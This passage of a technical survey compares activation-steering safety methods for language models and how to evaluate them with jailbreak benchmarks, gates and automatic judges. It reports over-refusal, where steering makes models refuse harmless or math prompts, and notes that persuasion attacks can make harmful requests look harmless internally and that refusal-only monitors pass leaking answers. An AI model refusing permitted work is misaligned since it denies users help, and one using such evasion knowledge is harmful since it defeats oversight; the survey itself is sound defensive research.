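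Yuan and colleagues tested two versions of a model on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The versions differed only in safety training, with one trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions. Safe-completion training made answers to ambiguous requests safer and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones. On malicious requests, it raised the helpfulness of safe answers by more than a point on a four-point scale, though partly because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe completions safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's answers. They found the safe completions more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

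The unsafe answers also became less harmful. In the human ratings, clearly unsafe answers fell by a third. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, but the two models differ in much more than their safety training.

Steering aims at similar behaviour in a model whose weights the operator can't or doesn't want to retrain.

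### SafeSteer (Ghosh et al.): a vector for each category of harm

Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSteer*, wanted safe text that stays on topic without an explicit refusal. One use they had in mind was a character in a crime game, who has to talk about crime and would spoil the game by refusing. SafeSteer (Ghosh et al.) computes a separate vector for each category of harm c:

v_c = mean(a over safe texts) − mean(a over unsafe texts in category c)

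Here, a is the output of the attention step at one layer, averaged over all tokens in a text. During generation, the system adds m × v_c at that layer for every token, where m sets the strength.

This vector points from harmful text towards harmless text. In the two-dimensional example at the start, a step in that direction made a safety-trained model more likely to answer a dangerous request. The risk is smaller here because the main tests appear to have used the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. These have no safety training, so they have little tendency to refuse, and steering could not weaken it much.

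The table shows the results on CatQA, a set of harmful questions, with general instructions from Alpaca as the safe texts. GPT-4 judged safety, and a reward model from NVIDIA scored helpfulness and coherence, typically between 0 and 4.

| Model | Category | Unsafe responses (%) | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Adult content | 70 → 60 | 0.57 → 0.41 | 2.16 → 2.10 |
| Llama 2 7B | Hate and violence | 80 → 0 | 0.66 → 0.73 | 2.29 → 1.97 |
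| Llama 2 7B | Physical harm | 80 → 0 | 0.78 → 0.93 | 2.29 → 1.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | Adult content | 87.5 → 0 | 0.87 → 1.00 | 2.72 → 3.54 |
| Llama 3 8B | Hate and violence | 92.5 → 0 | 1.01 → 1.22 | 2.95 → 2.73 |
| Llama 3 8B | Physical harm | 80 → 0 | 1.25 → 0.95 | 2.98 → 2.52 |

The 0% results are less conclusive than they look. Every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests about 40 test questions per category, and no failures in 40 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%. Ghosh and colleagues also report the best layer for each row. Helpfulness stayed low throughout, even where steering made the answers safe.

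Steering vectors made with closely matched harmless questions written by GPT-4 were worse than those made with unrelated Alpaca instructions. Llama 3's unsafe responses still fell to zero, but coherence dropped by 33 to 41%. Matched pairs help a probe by removing irrelevant differences, but for a steering vector they may leave a difference so small that much of it is noise.

Ghosh and colleagues tried to reduce this noise by pruning. They compute the difference in activations for each pair of harmful and harmless texts, measure its length, and average only the differences longer than the median. With four differences of lengths 1, 2, 5 and 6, the median is 3.5, so only the last two are averaged. They reason that a short difference may mean the model hasn't separated the harm from the topic. But a long difference could equally come from two texts on unrelated subjects, especially when the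 safe texts are generic.

They also tested the chat version of Llama 2, which is already fairly safe, to see whether steering would damage its answers. Average helpfulness went from 3.10 to 3.16 for questions about child abuse, from 3.29 to 3.46 for hate speech and from 3.30 to 3.03 for terrorism and organised crime. Scores for individual answers varied by much more than these changes, so steering made little difference. Contrastive activation addition, at the same strength, brought all three averages below 2.

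In one example, steering only partly redirects the answer to a question about the easiest way to win a fight. The unsteered model's answer is to kill the opponent. The steered answer begins with advice to fight fairly and keep one's temper, but then moves on to cleaning up afterwards and making arrangements with law enforcement.

SafeSteer (Ghosh et al.) has no gate, and the operator has to know the harm category before choosing a vector. A probe for each category could identify it, much as CAM-Steer estimates seven risks, but a misidentified category would lead to the wrong vector. Ghosh and colleagues studied only three categories from each of two datasets and concluded that the method isn't reliable enough to be the only safety filter in a real service.

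### Learning to Steer: a vector for each input

A question about hacking a bank account and a question about investing a pension need different safe answers. In *Learning to Steer*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025) therefore predict a separate steering vector for each input to LLaVA-1.5, a model that accepts images and text.

They first append two contrasting completions to each training prompt. For a harmful request, one completion treats the request as harmful and the other treats it as safe. For legal, financial and health questions, one treats the question as a matter for a human expert and the other as a matter for an AI. The target vector z is the difference between the two versions' layer 15 hidden states at the last token.

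This works only if someone knows which pair of completions suits the prompt, so a small neural network g learns to predict z from the prompt alone. It reads the prompt's last token at layer 30, and training minimises

‖z − g(h)‖²

For a new prompt, the system runs the network g once at the end of prefill and adds αg(h) at layer 15 to every generated token. g has one hidden layer of 100 units and can be trained without keeping the language model in memory.

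Parekh and colleagues tested the method on a 1,531-query split of MM-SafetyBench, in which the image carries the harmful or sensitive part of the request. They used 80% of the queries for training. Llama Guard estimates the probability that each answer is unsafe, and the unsafe score is the share of answers whose probability exceeds a threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0.5 up. Referral is the share of answers to legal, financial and health queries that mention consulting a professional.

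| System | Unsafe score | Referral to an expert | Response quality (0–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.276 | 25.0% | 6.92 |
| Random vector of equal length | 0.183 | 22.4% | 6.36 |
| One average vector, both kinds of completion | 0.161 | 32.9% | 6.61 |
| One average vector, harm completions only | 0.089 | 27.6% | 6.42 |
| Learning to Steer | 0.082 | 39.5% | 6.56 |

Averaging the steering vector over both kinds of completion weakens the effect of each, and averaging over the harm completions alone does little for referrals. A predicted vector does well on both harm and referrals, but its margin on referrals is small in absolute terms. The referral figures are all consistent with a test set of 76 questions, which would mean 30 referrals for Learning to Steer, 25 for the better average vector and 19 without steering. Parekh and colleagues counted a referral whenever the answer contained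 a phrase from a list, so an answer could give confident medical advice, add "consult a doctor" at the end and still count.

Like SafeSteer (Ghosh et al.), the method has no gate. The predicting network partly serves as one by choosing the direction, but nothing stops it from steering the response to a harmless question about a holiday photograph. An operator would need to add a gate or include ordinary questions in the training data with a target of zero.

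### AltSteer: refuse first, then offer an alternative

AltSteer (Kwon et al., August 2026) combines a gate with two steering vectors in a single pass, so that the answer opens with a refusal and continues with an explanation or alternative.

The refusal vector r compares harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmful prompts that it answers:

r = mean(h over refused harmful prompts) − mean(h over answered harmful prompts)

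Because both groups of prompts are harmful, most features that only reflect dangerous topics cancel out. Kwon and colleagues drew the prompts from 2,500 BeaverTails examples and read the hidden state at the last token of the chat template.

The alternative vector a is computed from prompts that the model refuses, run with two system prompts. The first tells the model to give a one-sentence refusal, a reason and a safe alternative. The second tells it to give a one-sentence refusal and nothing else. The vector is the mean state under the first minus the mean state under the second.

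Since both kinds of answer begin by refusing, a may still contain some of the refusal direction. AltSteer removes it by orthogonalisation:

a′ = a − ((a · r) / (r · r)) r

If r = (2, 0) and a = (1, 3), then a · r = 2 and r · r = 4, so a′ = (1, 3) − 0.5 × (2, 0) = (0, 3). Because a′ is at a right angle to r, adding it doesn't change how far the state lies along the refusal direction at that layer.

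The gate uses r as well. At the end of prefill, AltSteer takes the cosine similarity between the last token's state and the refusal vector at each of the L layers, and averages them:

s = (1/L) Σ cos(h_l, r_l)

The method steers if s, the mean similarity across layers, is above 0. For example, if four layers have similarities of 0.10, −0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, s is 0.05, so the method steers.

The formula doesn't guarantee that refused and accepted prompts fall on opposite sides of zero, though Kwon and colleagues describe zero as a boundary that needs no tuning. If refused prompts averaged 3 along r and accepted ones 1, both would score above zero and the gate would always be open. A gate that read only layer 14 of Qwen2.5 fired on nearly everything. Averaging over all layers solved this, but moving the threshold from 0 to −0.1 on Qwen cut the gate's accuracy from 92% to 44%, and moving it to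 0.1 cut it to 84%. An operator should therefore check the boundary on every new model.

Once the gate is open, AltSteer adds both vectors at one layer, in proportions that change with the decoding step i:

h′ = h + λ_r(i) r + λ_a(i) a′

λ_r(i) = λ_r(0) × (1 − √(i/T))

λ_a(i) = λ_a(0) × (1 + √(i/T))

T is the maximum length of the answer, 512 tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B, the steering vectors are added at layer 13, with starting strengths of 1.5 for refusal and 1.0 for the alternative. The last column uses the two-dimensional vectors above.

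| Step | Refusal strength | Alternative strength | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 | (3, 3) |
| 20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | (2.4, 3.6) |
| 128 | 0.75 | 1.50 | (1.5, 4.5) |
| 512 | 0 | 2.00 | (0, 6) |

The square root makes the balance shift quickly at first, and the two strengths are equal by about the twentieth token. Kwon and colleagues also measured the similarity between Llama's state and the refusal direction before each addition. It fell below zero at about the twenty-fifth token, as the text moved from "I can't provide" to "However, I can provide information".

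The AltSteer paper compared several schedules with the gate switched off, measuring how often a response both refused and offered an alternative. AltSteer's own schedule scored 96% on MaliciousInstruct and 80% on JailbreakBench, two sets of 100 harmful requests. Reversing it, so that refusal grew stronger, gave 79% and 72%. Switching from one vector to the other after the first sentence gave 11% and 12%, probably because Llama's bare refusals tend to end with that sentence. A variant that followed the model's measured match with refusal, instead of counting tokens, scored slightly higher than AltSteer's own schedule, at 97% and 83%. It could also suit short answers better, since a 100-token answer covers only the first fifth of a 512-token schedule.

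### What AltSteer gains and what it leaks

On Llama, the share of responses that refuse and offer an alternative rose from 34% to 62% on BeaverTails, 13% to 79% on AdvBench, 16% to 92% on MaliciousInstruct and 13% to 81% on JailbreakBench. The judge, GPT-4o, also counted an explanation of why the request is harmful as an alternative, so the figures don't show how many responses gave users something they could act on.

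A response that offers an alternative can still contain harmful content. The leakage rate is the share of these responses that do. The last column shows them as a share of all harmful prompts, which is the leakage rate multiplied by the share of responses that offer an alternative. All figures are percentages for the four test sets combined. AdaSteer adjusts the strength of refusal steering to the prompt.

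| System | Offers an alternative | Leakage rate | Safe alternatives | Leaked, of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 8.6 | 22.4 | 2.1 |
| + CAST | 21.9 | 1.2 | 21.6 | 0.3 |
| + AdaSteer | 39.4 | 10.7 | 35.1 | 4.2 |
| + SafeSwitch | 30.7 | 2.0 | 30.1 | 0.6 |
| + SafeSteer (Ghosh et al.) | 32.0 | 3.0 | 31.0 | 1.0 |
| + AltSteer | 74.6 | 18.0 | 61.1 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.8 | 6.1 | 84.3 | 5.5 |
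| + CAST | 70.6 | 4.2 | 67.6 | 3.0 |
| + AdaSteer | 82.6 | 14.6 | 70.5 | 12.1 |
| + SafeSwitch | 94.0 | 3.7 | 90.5 | 3.5 |
| + SafeSteer (Ghosh et al.) | 90.2 | 5.8 | 85.0 | 5.2 |
| + AltSteer | 90.3 | 8.0 | 83.1 | 7.2 |

AltSteer nearly triples the rate of safe alternatives on Llama, but leaked alternatives also rise, from about 2% to 13% of harmful prompts. Unsteered Qwen already offers alternatives most of the time, and AltSteer makes it produce slightly fewer safe ones and more leaked ones. SafeSwitch does best on Qwen, perhaps because its refusal head was trained on refusals that gave reasons. However, it also increases over-refusal, with compliance on XSTest's harmless questions falling from 96.8% to 74.4%.

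The Llama row for SafeSteer (Ghosh et al.) may contain an error. In that row, SafeSteer offered alternatives on 92% of MaliciousInstruct prompts, the same as AltSteer, but on at most 39% of any other set. If the true figure were close to the unsteered model's 16%, the average would fall from 32% to about 26%, and steering would provide almost no gain.

At least some of the extra leaks on Llama occurred in responses that GPT-4o labelled as refusals. Weighted by the size of the test sets, the refusal rate was 85% without AltSteer and 84% with it. Only about 2% of AltSteer's responses offered an alternative without refusing, so at least 11% of harmful prompts must have received a response that was labelled as a refusal but also leaked. Without steering, the figure is at most 2%. A monitor that checks only whether the model refused would pass all of these leaking responses.

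The refusal vector reduces leakage. The leakage rate was 24.9% with only the alternative vector and 5.5% with only the refusal vector, but the refusal vector alone did not make Llama offer alternatives any more often than before. In an example from Kwon and colleagues, a user asked for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities. With only the alternative vector, Llama offered a toy example of an attack on a login system. AltSteer made it refuse, ask whether it could help with something else, and then offer information on reporting vulnerabilities responsibly.

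These judgements seem fairly reliable. On 200 responses that offered alternatives, GPT-4o's leakage labels matched the majority view of three human annotators 98% of the time. A stricter second judge, GPT-4o-mini, put AltSteer's rate of safe alternatives on Llama at 51.9%, still well above AdaSteer's 29.9%. A bigger concern is that Kwon and colleagues chose the steering strengths using the same four test sets, which probably inflates the results.

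AltSteer leaves Llama almost unchanged on harmless tasks, but in the same paper's re-test of CAST, math performance collapses. AlpacaEval scores are relative to the unsteered model, which scores 50 by definition.

| Test on Llama 3.1 8B | No steering | CAST | AdaSteer | SafeSwitch | AltSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.6 | 0.4 | 71.8 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| MATH500 | 31.8 | 1.4 | 31.2 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
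| AlpacaEval | 50.0 | 37.8 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 |
| XSTest compliance | 93.6 | 87.6 | 94.4 | 78.8 | 93.6 |

Kwon and colleagues configured CAST with its published grid search, which selected layer 13 and a threshold of 0.25. Many mathematics problems fell on the harmful side of that threshold, so CAST applied its refusal vector to them, and its GSM8K score on Qwen fell from 82.9% to 1.1%. A second team saw the same failure in its tests of AlphaSteer, where CAST solved no mathematics problems. Both teams were promoting a rival method and had little reason to tune CAST carefully, but CAST's own developers had measured false alarms only on Alpaca instructions, which would not have revealed the problem.

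On Llama, a simpler method matched or beat AltSteer on all four test sets, with 65% against 62% on BeaverTails and 90% against 79% on AdvBench. Kwon and colleagues let the model answer normally, used a list of phrases to spot bare refusals, and asked the model to rewrite them using a related safety guideline. They did not report the method's leakage. It averaged 1.6 model calls per prompt, compared with one for AltSteer, but the test consisted of harmful requests. In ordinary traffic, where bare refusals are rare and short, it would add little computation. The method also needs no access to hidden states, so AltSteer makes most sense for a service that can't wait for a second answer.

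### Harmful requests that the model accepts

AltSteer's gate detected 76.5% of harmful prompts on Llama and 80.6% on Qwen, with precision of 95.9% and 98.9%. It fired on 94% of prompts in MaliciousInstruct and 92% in JailbreakBench, so most of the misses must come from the two larger sets. Adding a harmless question and answer before the harmful request reduced its detection rate on the two smaller sets only from 93% to 89.5%.

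The gate's precision is high because the test was easy. The published figures are consistent with a harmless set made up of XSTest, MATH500 and GSM8K, in which nearly nine in ten questions are mathematics problems. If that was the set, the gate fired on 44 of 2,069 harmless questions on Llama, or about 2%. If most of those 44 were among the 250 questions from XSTest, the false-alarm rate on harmless questions that sound dangerous would be closer to 18%.

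The misses raise a more basic problem, which is that a gate built on refusal opens when the model is already leaning towards refusing, although a safeguard is most valuable when the model isn't. AltSteer's refusal vector makes this worse because its negative end is averaged over harmful prompts that the model answered. New prompts of the same kind should tend to score below zero and keep the gate closed.

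The findings of Zhao and colleagues support the same conclusion, because AltSteer reads the last token of the chat template, where hidden states mainly reflect refusal. Their detector, Latent Guard, uses the last token of the instruction instead. It recognised 94% of the harmful prompts that Llama 2 accepted, 59% of those that Llama 3 accepted and 55% of those that Qwen2 accepted.

Kwon and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about Latent Guard. They reported that it missed many harmful prompts from AdvBench and JailbreakBench that their own gate caught. The choice of prompts could explain much of this. Llama refuses 93% of both sets without steering, so a refusal signal is bound to do well on them. A fair comparison would measure recall only on harmful prompts that the unsteered model answers, but Kwon and colleagues do not report this. Llama refused 85% of the prompts in their four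 test sets, so a gate that found 76.5% could in principle have missed every prompt that Llama answered.

The results after steering fit this explanation. AltSteer did not raise Llama's refusal rate. On Mistral 7B, which refuses far less often, it raised refusals only a little, from 42% to 51% on JailbreakBench and from 43% to 46% on MaliciousInstruct, while accuracy on MATH500 fell from 9.8% to 7.4%. The gate may not be the only cause, since switching it off didn't raise Llama's refusals on JailbreakBench either. AltSteer improves refusals that the model would have given anyway, but does little to stop harmful answers.

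Even a probe for harmfulness can't help when the model doesn't represent a request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that some persuasion attacks, which argue for granting a harmful request, made the model's internal state look harmless at both positions. Latent Guard still caught 42 to 75% of the successful persuasion attacks, depending on the model, but catching the rest would require checking the answer itself.

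### Which requests suit which response

When a user states an intention to harm someone, the model should refuse. Yuan and colleagues' policy requires this even when the requested information is general enough to be allowed otherwise, because the doubt about intent that justifies redirection is gone. Refusal is also safer when a single correct detail could do serious damage, as with weapons. On Llama, AltSteer added about 39 safe alternatives and 11 leaks per 100 harmful prompts, or 3.4 safe alternatives per leak. That tradeoff could be reasonable for questions about petty theft, but not about pathogens.

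Redirection suits requests in which only the operational detail is dangerous. Under the policy Yuan and colleagues describe, a model can answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods, which is enough for a worried owner but of little use to a thief. Legal, financial and medical questions are usually harmless, and the safe answer is general information with a referral to a professional. For personal and distressing subjects, an explanation and a source of help are also better than a curt or disapproving refusal, which may discourage someone from asking again.

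A probe score just above the threshold is more likely to be a false alarm than a high score, and a redirected answer serves a user with an innocent request better than a refusal does. A system could therefore redirect at moderate scores and refuse at high ones, as long as it also refuses the most dangerous subjects at moderate scores. To set those limits, an operator would need leakage rates for each category of harm, but Kwon and colleagues report them only for whole test sets.

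## Testing the detector and the intervention together

A gated system can produce a harmful answer because its probe missed the request or because the steering didn't work. A single attack success rate (ASR) for the whole system doesn't show which failure occurred, and each needs a different fix. Developers can tell them apart by testing the probe alone, then the intervention with a perfect gate, and then the complete system, using the same prompts and judge each time.

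### From the probe to the whole system

To test the probe, developers run the unsteered model on labelled prompts and compare the gate's decisions with the labels. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the gate flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the gate flags.

The threshold has to come from separate data. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, report recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, the strict setting they expect a live monitor to use. In earlier work they cite, a probe tested on unfamiliar data had 43% recall at that setting, compared with about 55% for the best language-model monitor.

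In the next test, the labels replace the probe. The system steers every harmful prompt and leaves every harmless one alone, so any harmful answers that remain are failures of the intervention. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) scores steering in a way that suits this test:

score = (1/n) Σ M_i Q_i

The score is the fraction of answers that both show the intended behaviour (M_i = 1) and are coherent (Q_i = 1). If 90 of 100 answers show the behaviour but 20 of those 90 are incoherent, the score is 0.70. A second run forces the gate open on harmless prompts to measure how a false alarm affects an answer.

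Developers then run the complete system with every setting fixed and measure its ASR on harmful prompts, its over-refusal on harmless ones and its accuracy on general tasks. They compare each figure with the unsteered model's. *CounterSteer* (2026), which covers malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, rejects any defence that reaches an ASR of zero by refusing to act. It also measures usefulness on benign traffic with the defence switched on throughout.

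### The combined harm rate

Let r be the share of harmful prompts that the gate flags, a₀ the share of missed prompts that get a harmful answer, and a₁ the share of steered prompts that do. The harm rate of the whole system is:

harm rate = (1 − r)a₀ + r a₁

With r = 0.95, a₀ = 0.60 and a₁ = 0.02, this gives 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.030 + 0.019 = 4.9%. About three fifths of the harm comes from the 5% of prompts that the probe missed. Halving a₁ would lower the total to about 4.0%, while halving the number of misses would lower it to about 3.5%, so improving the probe would help more here than improving the steering vector.

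The formula is exact only if a₀ is measured on the prompts that the gate missed. If the unsteered model answers 30% of all harmful prompts but 60% of those the gate misses, using the overall figure gives 3.4% instead of 4.9%. Such a gap is likely with a gate like AltSteer's, which tends to open when the model is already inclined to refuse. a₁ can also be inaccurate, because the perfect-gate test includes difficult prompts that the real gate would miss.

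### How many interventions hit harmless requests

Now suppose that a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and that its probe has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. With the same values of a₀ and a₁, the results are:

| Requests | Number | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, steered | 950 | 19 |
| Harmful, missed | 50 | 30 |
| Harmless, steered | 990 | 0 |
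| Harmless, left alone | 98,010 | 0 |

The gate fires 1,940 times, and 990 of those interventions affect harmless requests, so precision is 49% even though both of the probe's error rates look small. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% would reduce the number of harmless requests steered to 99 and raise precision to 91%.

A test needs many harmless prompts to establish such rates. If 10 out of 1,000 trigger the gate, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. The rate also depends heavily on what people write. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), Fomin tested a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B, using datasets the probe had not been trained on. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe flagged 0.4% of the instructions in Dolly, a general instruction dataset, and 17.4% of the business emails in the Enron collection. At the Enron rate, a service that handled mostly similar email would steer about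 17,000 of the 99,000 harmless requests in the example.

### What the usual test sets can show

No single dataset covers all of these measures.

| Test sets | Contents | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct, JailbreakBench | Direct harmful requests | A basic check of recall and ASR | Many chat models already refuse most of them |
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench | Harmful requests sorted by category | Finding categories that the probe misses | Some categories are matters of policy |
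| WildJailbreak | Disguised harmful requests, with some harmless lookalikes | Recall on unusual wording | Its attacks are fixed, so they don't adapt to the defence |
| XSTest, OR-Bench | Harmless requests that sound dangerous | Over-refusal | Much harder than ordinary traffic |
| Alpaca, Dolly | Ordinary instructions | False alarms on easy requests | Few alarming words |
| MMLU, TriviaQA, GSM8K | Knowledge and arithmetic questions | General damage to the model | No questions on sensitive subjects |

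Some studies test on both harmful and harmless prompts. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), for example, uses 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and 250 harmless ones from XSTest. General accuracy benchmarks can't replace either set. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering made several models easier to jailbreak, while their MMLU and TriviaQA scores typically changed by less than 5 points.

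Averages over datasets can also hide large changes. David and Fomin tried adding short instructions to the end of a prompt before reading the probe. On Llama 3.1 8B, an instruction to read the message carefully changed the average AUROC over nine datasets by less than half a point on a 100-point scale. But AUROC on one of them, Mosscap, fell from 83 to 63, and gains on other datasets offset the drop.

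*INSEP* (2026), which tests defences against the removal of a model's refusals, combines the measures into one score:

score = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU after / MMLU before)

Coherence and directness measure the quality of the responses. Taking the minimum stops a good result on one measure from making up for a bad result on another. A system with 5% harm, 98% coherence, 95% directness, 40% over-refusal and unchanged MMLU accuracy would score 0.95 × 0.60 × 1 = 0.57. The score is useful for ranking systems, but an operator also needs the components, because a system that writes gibberish could also score 0.57.

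### PatchBench: damage close to the repair

XSTest and MMLU use the same questions for every model, whatever the steering was meant to fix. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail et al., 2026) instead starts from requests that a particular model has answered harmfully, and tests how steering changes that model's responses to similar prompts.

The prompts came from 37 public jailbreak datasets. Of the 27,870 collected, 15,314 remained after duplicates, malformed items and prompts with only weak harmful intent were removed. Running these on eight open models gave 122,512 answers. WildGuard, a safety classifier, flagged 6,380 answers that were unsafe and did what the prompt asked. A language model compared pairs of these to rank them by harmfulness, and people reviewed the top 200 for each model and kept 50 per model. Of the resulting 400 confirmed failures, about 39% concern weapons, 36% cyberattacks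 and the rest crime, fraud and abuse.

For each failure, another language model writes 29 similar prompts, called neighbours. Nineteen are harmful, including paraphrases, translations and misspelled versions. Five are harmless prompts with the same structure as the original, and five reuse its alarming words in a harmless context. Two scores summarise the results:

- The Harmful Neighbour Correction Score (HNCS) is the share of refusals among the original prompt and its 19 harmful neighbours.
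- The Benign Neighbour Preservation Score (BNPS) is the share of the ten harmless neighbours that the model does not refuse.

Collateral damage is the drop in BNPS after steering. Canesse and colleagues tested AlphaSteer, AdaSteer and CAST. They also tested AST, an always-on method that uses the same refusal vector as CAST at the same strength. Each cell below gives HNCS first and BNPS second, in per cent.

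| Model | No steering | AlphaSteer | AdaSteer | AST (always on) | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 92.5 / 94.2 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 |
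| Llama 4 Scout | 18.0 / 98.6 | 79.7 / 74.8 | 73.6 / 84.2 | 62.5 / 94.5 | 44.6 / 94.6 |

No method was best on every model. AlphaSteer did very well on Qwen, but it made Llama 3.1 refuse about a quarter of the harmless neighbours. The trade-off was still present in the largest model, Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters in total.

The damage often did not show up in MMLU scores. With CAST, Llama 3.1's MMLU accuracy fell by 0.07 points and Gemma's by 0.52, while their BNPS fell by 26.3 and 22.0 points. With AdaSteer, by contrast, Mistral's MMLU accuracy fell by 11.9 points but its BNPS fell by only 3.2.

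Since AST and CAST use the same vector and strength, CAST with a perfect gate would have roughly AST's HNCS and the unsteered model's BNPS. On Llama 3.1, those scores are 88.4% and 97.1%. CAST scored 81.5% and 70.8%, so most of the loss from its imperfect gate was on harmless prompts. On Gemma, CAST lost 28.6 points of HNCS and 22.0 of BNPS because of its gate.

The same pairs of results give an estimate of how often the gate fired, if CAST's share of AST's effect equals the share of prompts that it steered:

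| Model | Harmful neighbours steered | Harmless neighbours steered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 76% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 61% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58% | 31% |

These estimates are rough, partly because CAST steers only the layers after the one its gate reads. (On Llama 4 Scout, AST did too little damage for the calculation to work.) Still, the estimates are far above the 1.5% false-alarm rate that the same kind of calculation gave for CAST on Alpaca instructions. The gate's training and validation prompts came from PatchBench itself, so unfamiliar data can't explain the difference. The gate seems to have trouble separating harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them.

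On Llama 3.1, AlphaSteer mostly damaged responses to harmless prompts that had the same structure as the harmful one, while on Gemma, CAST mostly damaged responses to those that had the same words. An operator could use this breakdown by type of resemblance to decide which harmless examples to add to the training data.

BNPS is measured on near neighbours of harmful requests, which are rare in ordinary traffic, and it counts any response that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is wrong or incoherent. It therefore doesn't estimate the rate of good answers in a live service. AST lowered Qwen's MMLU accuracy by 20.8 points, so some of the answers counted as preserved were probably worse than before. HNCS can understate success because it counts a safe answer that redirects the user without refusing as a failure.

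Small differences in score between methods mean little, because the scores depend on which model writes the neighbours. When Canesse and colleagues used GPT-4o to write them instead of Mistral Large, CAST's BNPS dropped by another 10 points on both Llama 3.1 and Gemma, but the ranking of the methods, averaged over the four smaller models, stayed the same.

### When the judge is wrong

Nearly all of these measures depend on an automatic judge. The kind that takes the least compute searches for refusal phrases. For example, the keyword judge in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a response as a successful jailbreak if it has at least 10 characters, contains none of 30 refusal phrases and isn't an error message or a block by the provider.

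A judge that identifies refusals by keyword mistakes safe redirected answers for jailbreaks. If a user asks which products are dangerous to mix, "Never combine bleach with other cleaners. Soap and water will do the job" is a safe answer, but the judge counts it as a jailbreak because it contains no refusal phrase. A comparison that relies on keywords will therefore favour suppressive interventions over redirection, regardless of which works better.

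Keyword judges also do badly on ordinary responses. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), three experts labelled 100 responses to harmful prompts. A keyword judge matched their majority label in 62% of cases and labelled 53.2% of the failed jailbreaks as successful. A GPT-4 judge matched the majority label in 92% of cases and mislabelled 4.8% of the failed jailbreaks. Both judges missed 13.2% of the successful ones. *PandaGuard* (2025) also found that a rule-based judge reported higher attack success rates than language-model judges did for every attack, defence and category of harm.

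Incoherent text can make steering seem either less or more effective than it is. A judge that checks for refusals counts gibberish as a successful attack, while one that checks for harmful content may count it as safe, so a steering vector that destroys the model's ability to write can get a high safety score. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) therefore checks coherence before it reports any defence result. It also chooses the steering strength separately for each model, since a strength that protected one model made a related one comply with harmful requests.

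Separate labels avoid most of this confusion, because redirected answers no longer have to be counted as either refusals or jailbreaks. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) sorts responses into refusals, harmful compliance, harmless compliance and incoherent text. The judge in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) records separately whether a response refuses and whether it gives useful, safe help, so a refusal with a good alternative counts as both.

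Better labels still need an accurate judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of responses with human labels. The most accurate, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each one. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, and wrongly called 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attacks successful. The team that built JADES also built the first set, which may have helped it there, but JADES was also the most accurate judge on the second set.

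The second set contains 330 responses with no outright refusals, and people labelled 73 of them as successful attacks. Mu's figures imply that the simpler JailbreakBench judge counted 85 successes, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real ones. The resulting ASR of 26% is close to the true 22% only because these errors partly cancel, and they may not cancel in the same way for two different defences.

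False positives inflate the reported ASR most when the true rate is low. If a judge with perfect recall and a 5.8% false-positive rate scored the system with a 4.9% harm rate, the reported ASR would be 0.049 + 0.951 × 0.058 = 10.4%. More than half of the reported failures would be the judge's mistakes. The distortion would be smaller if most safe answers were plain refusals, which judges usually recognise.

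*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is more pessimistic about automatic judges. It compares their verdicts with 6,642 human labels on attacked models' outputs and finds accuracy only slightly above chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. However, people labelled only outputs that another automatic judge had already called harmful, which leaves out obvious refusals and makes the sample much harder to judge than a typical set of answers. The finding is still relevant to steering because steered models can produce odd or half-compliant text, and the paper warns that defences that make a model write nonsense may reduce a judge's accuracy further.

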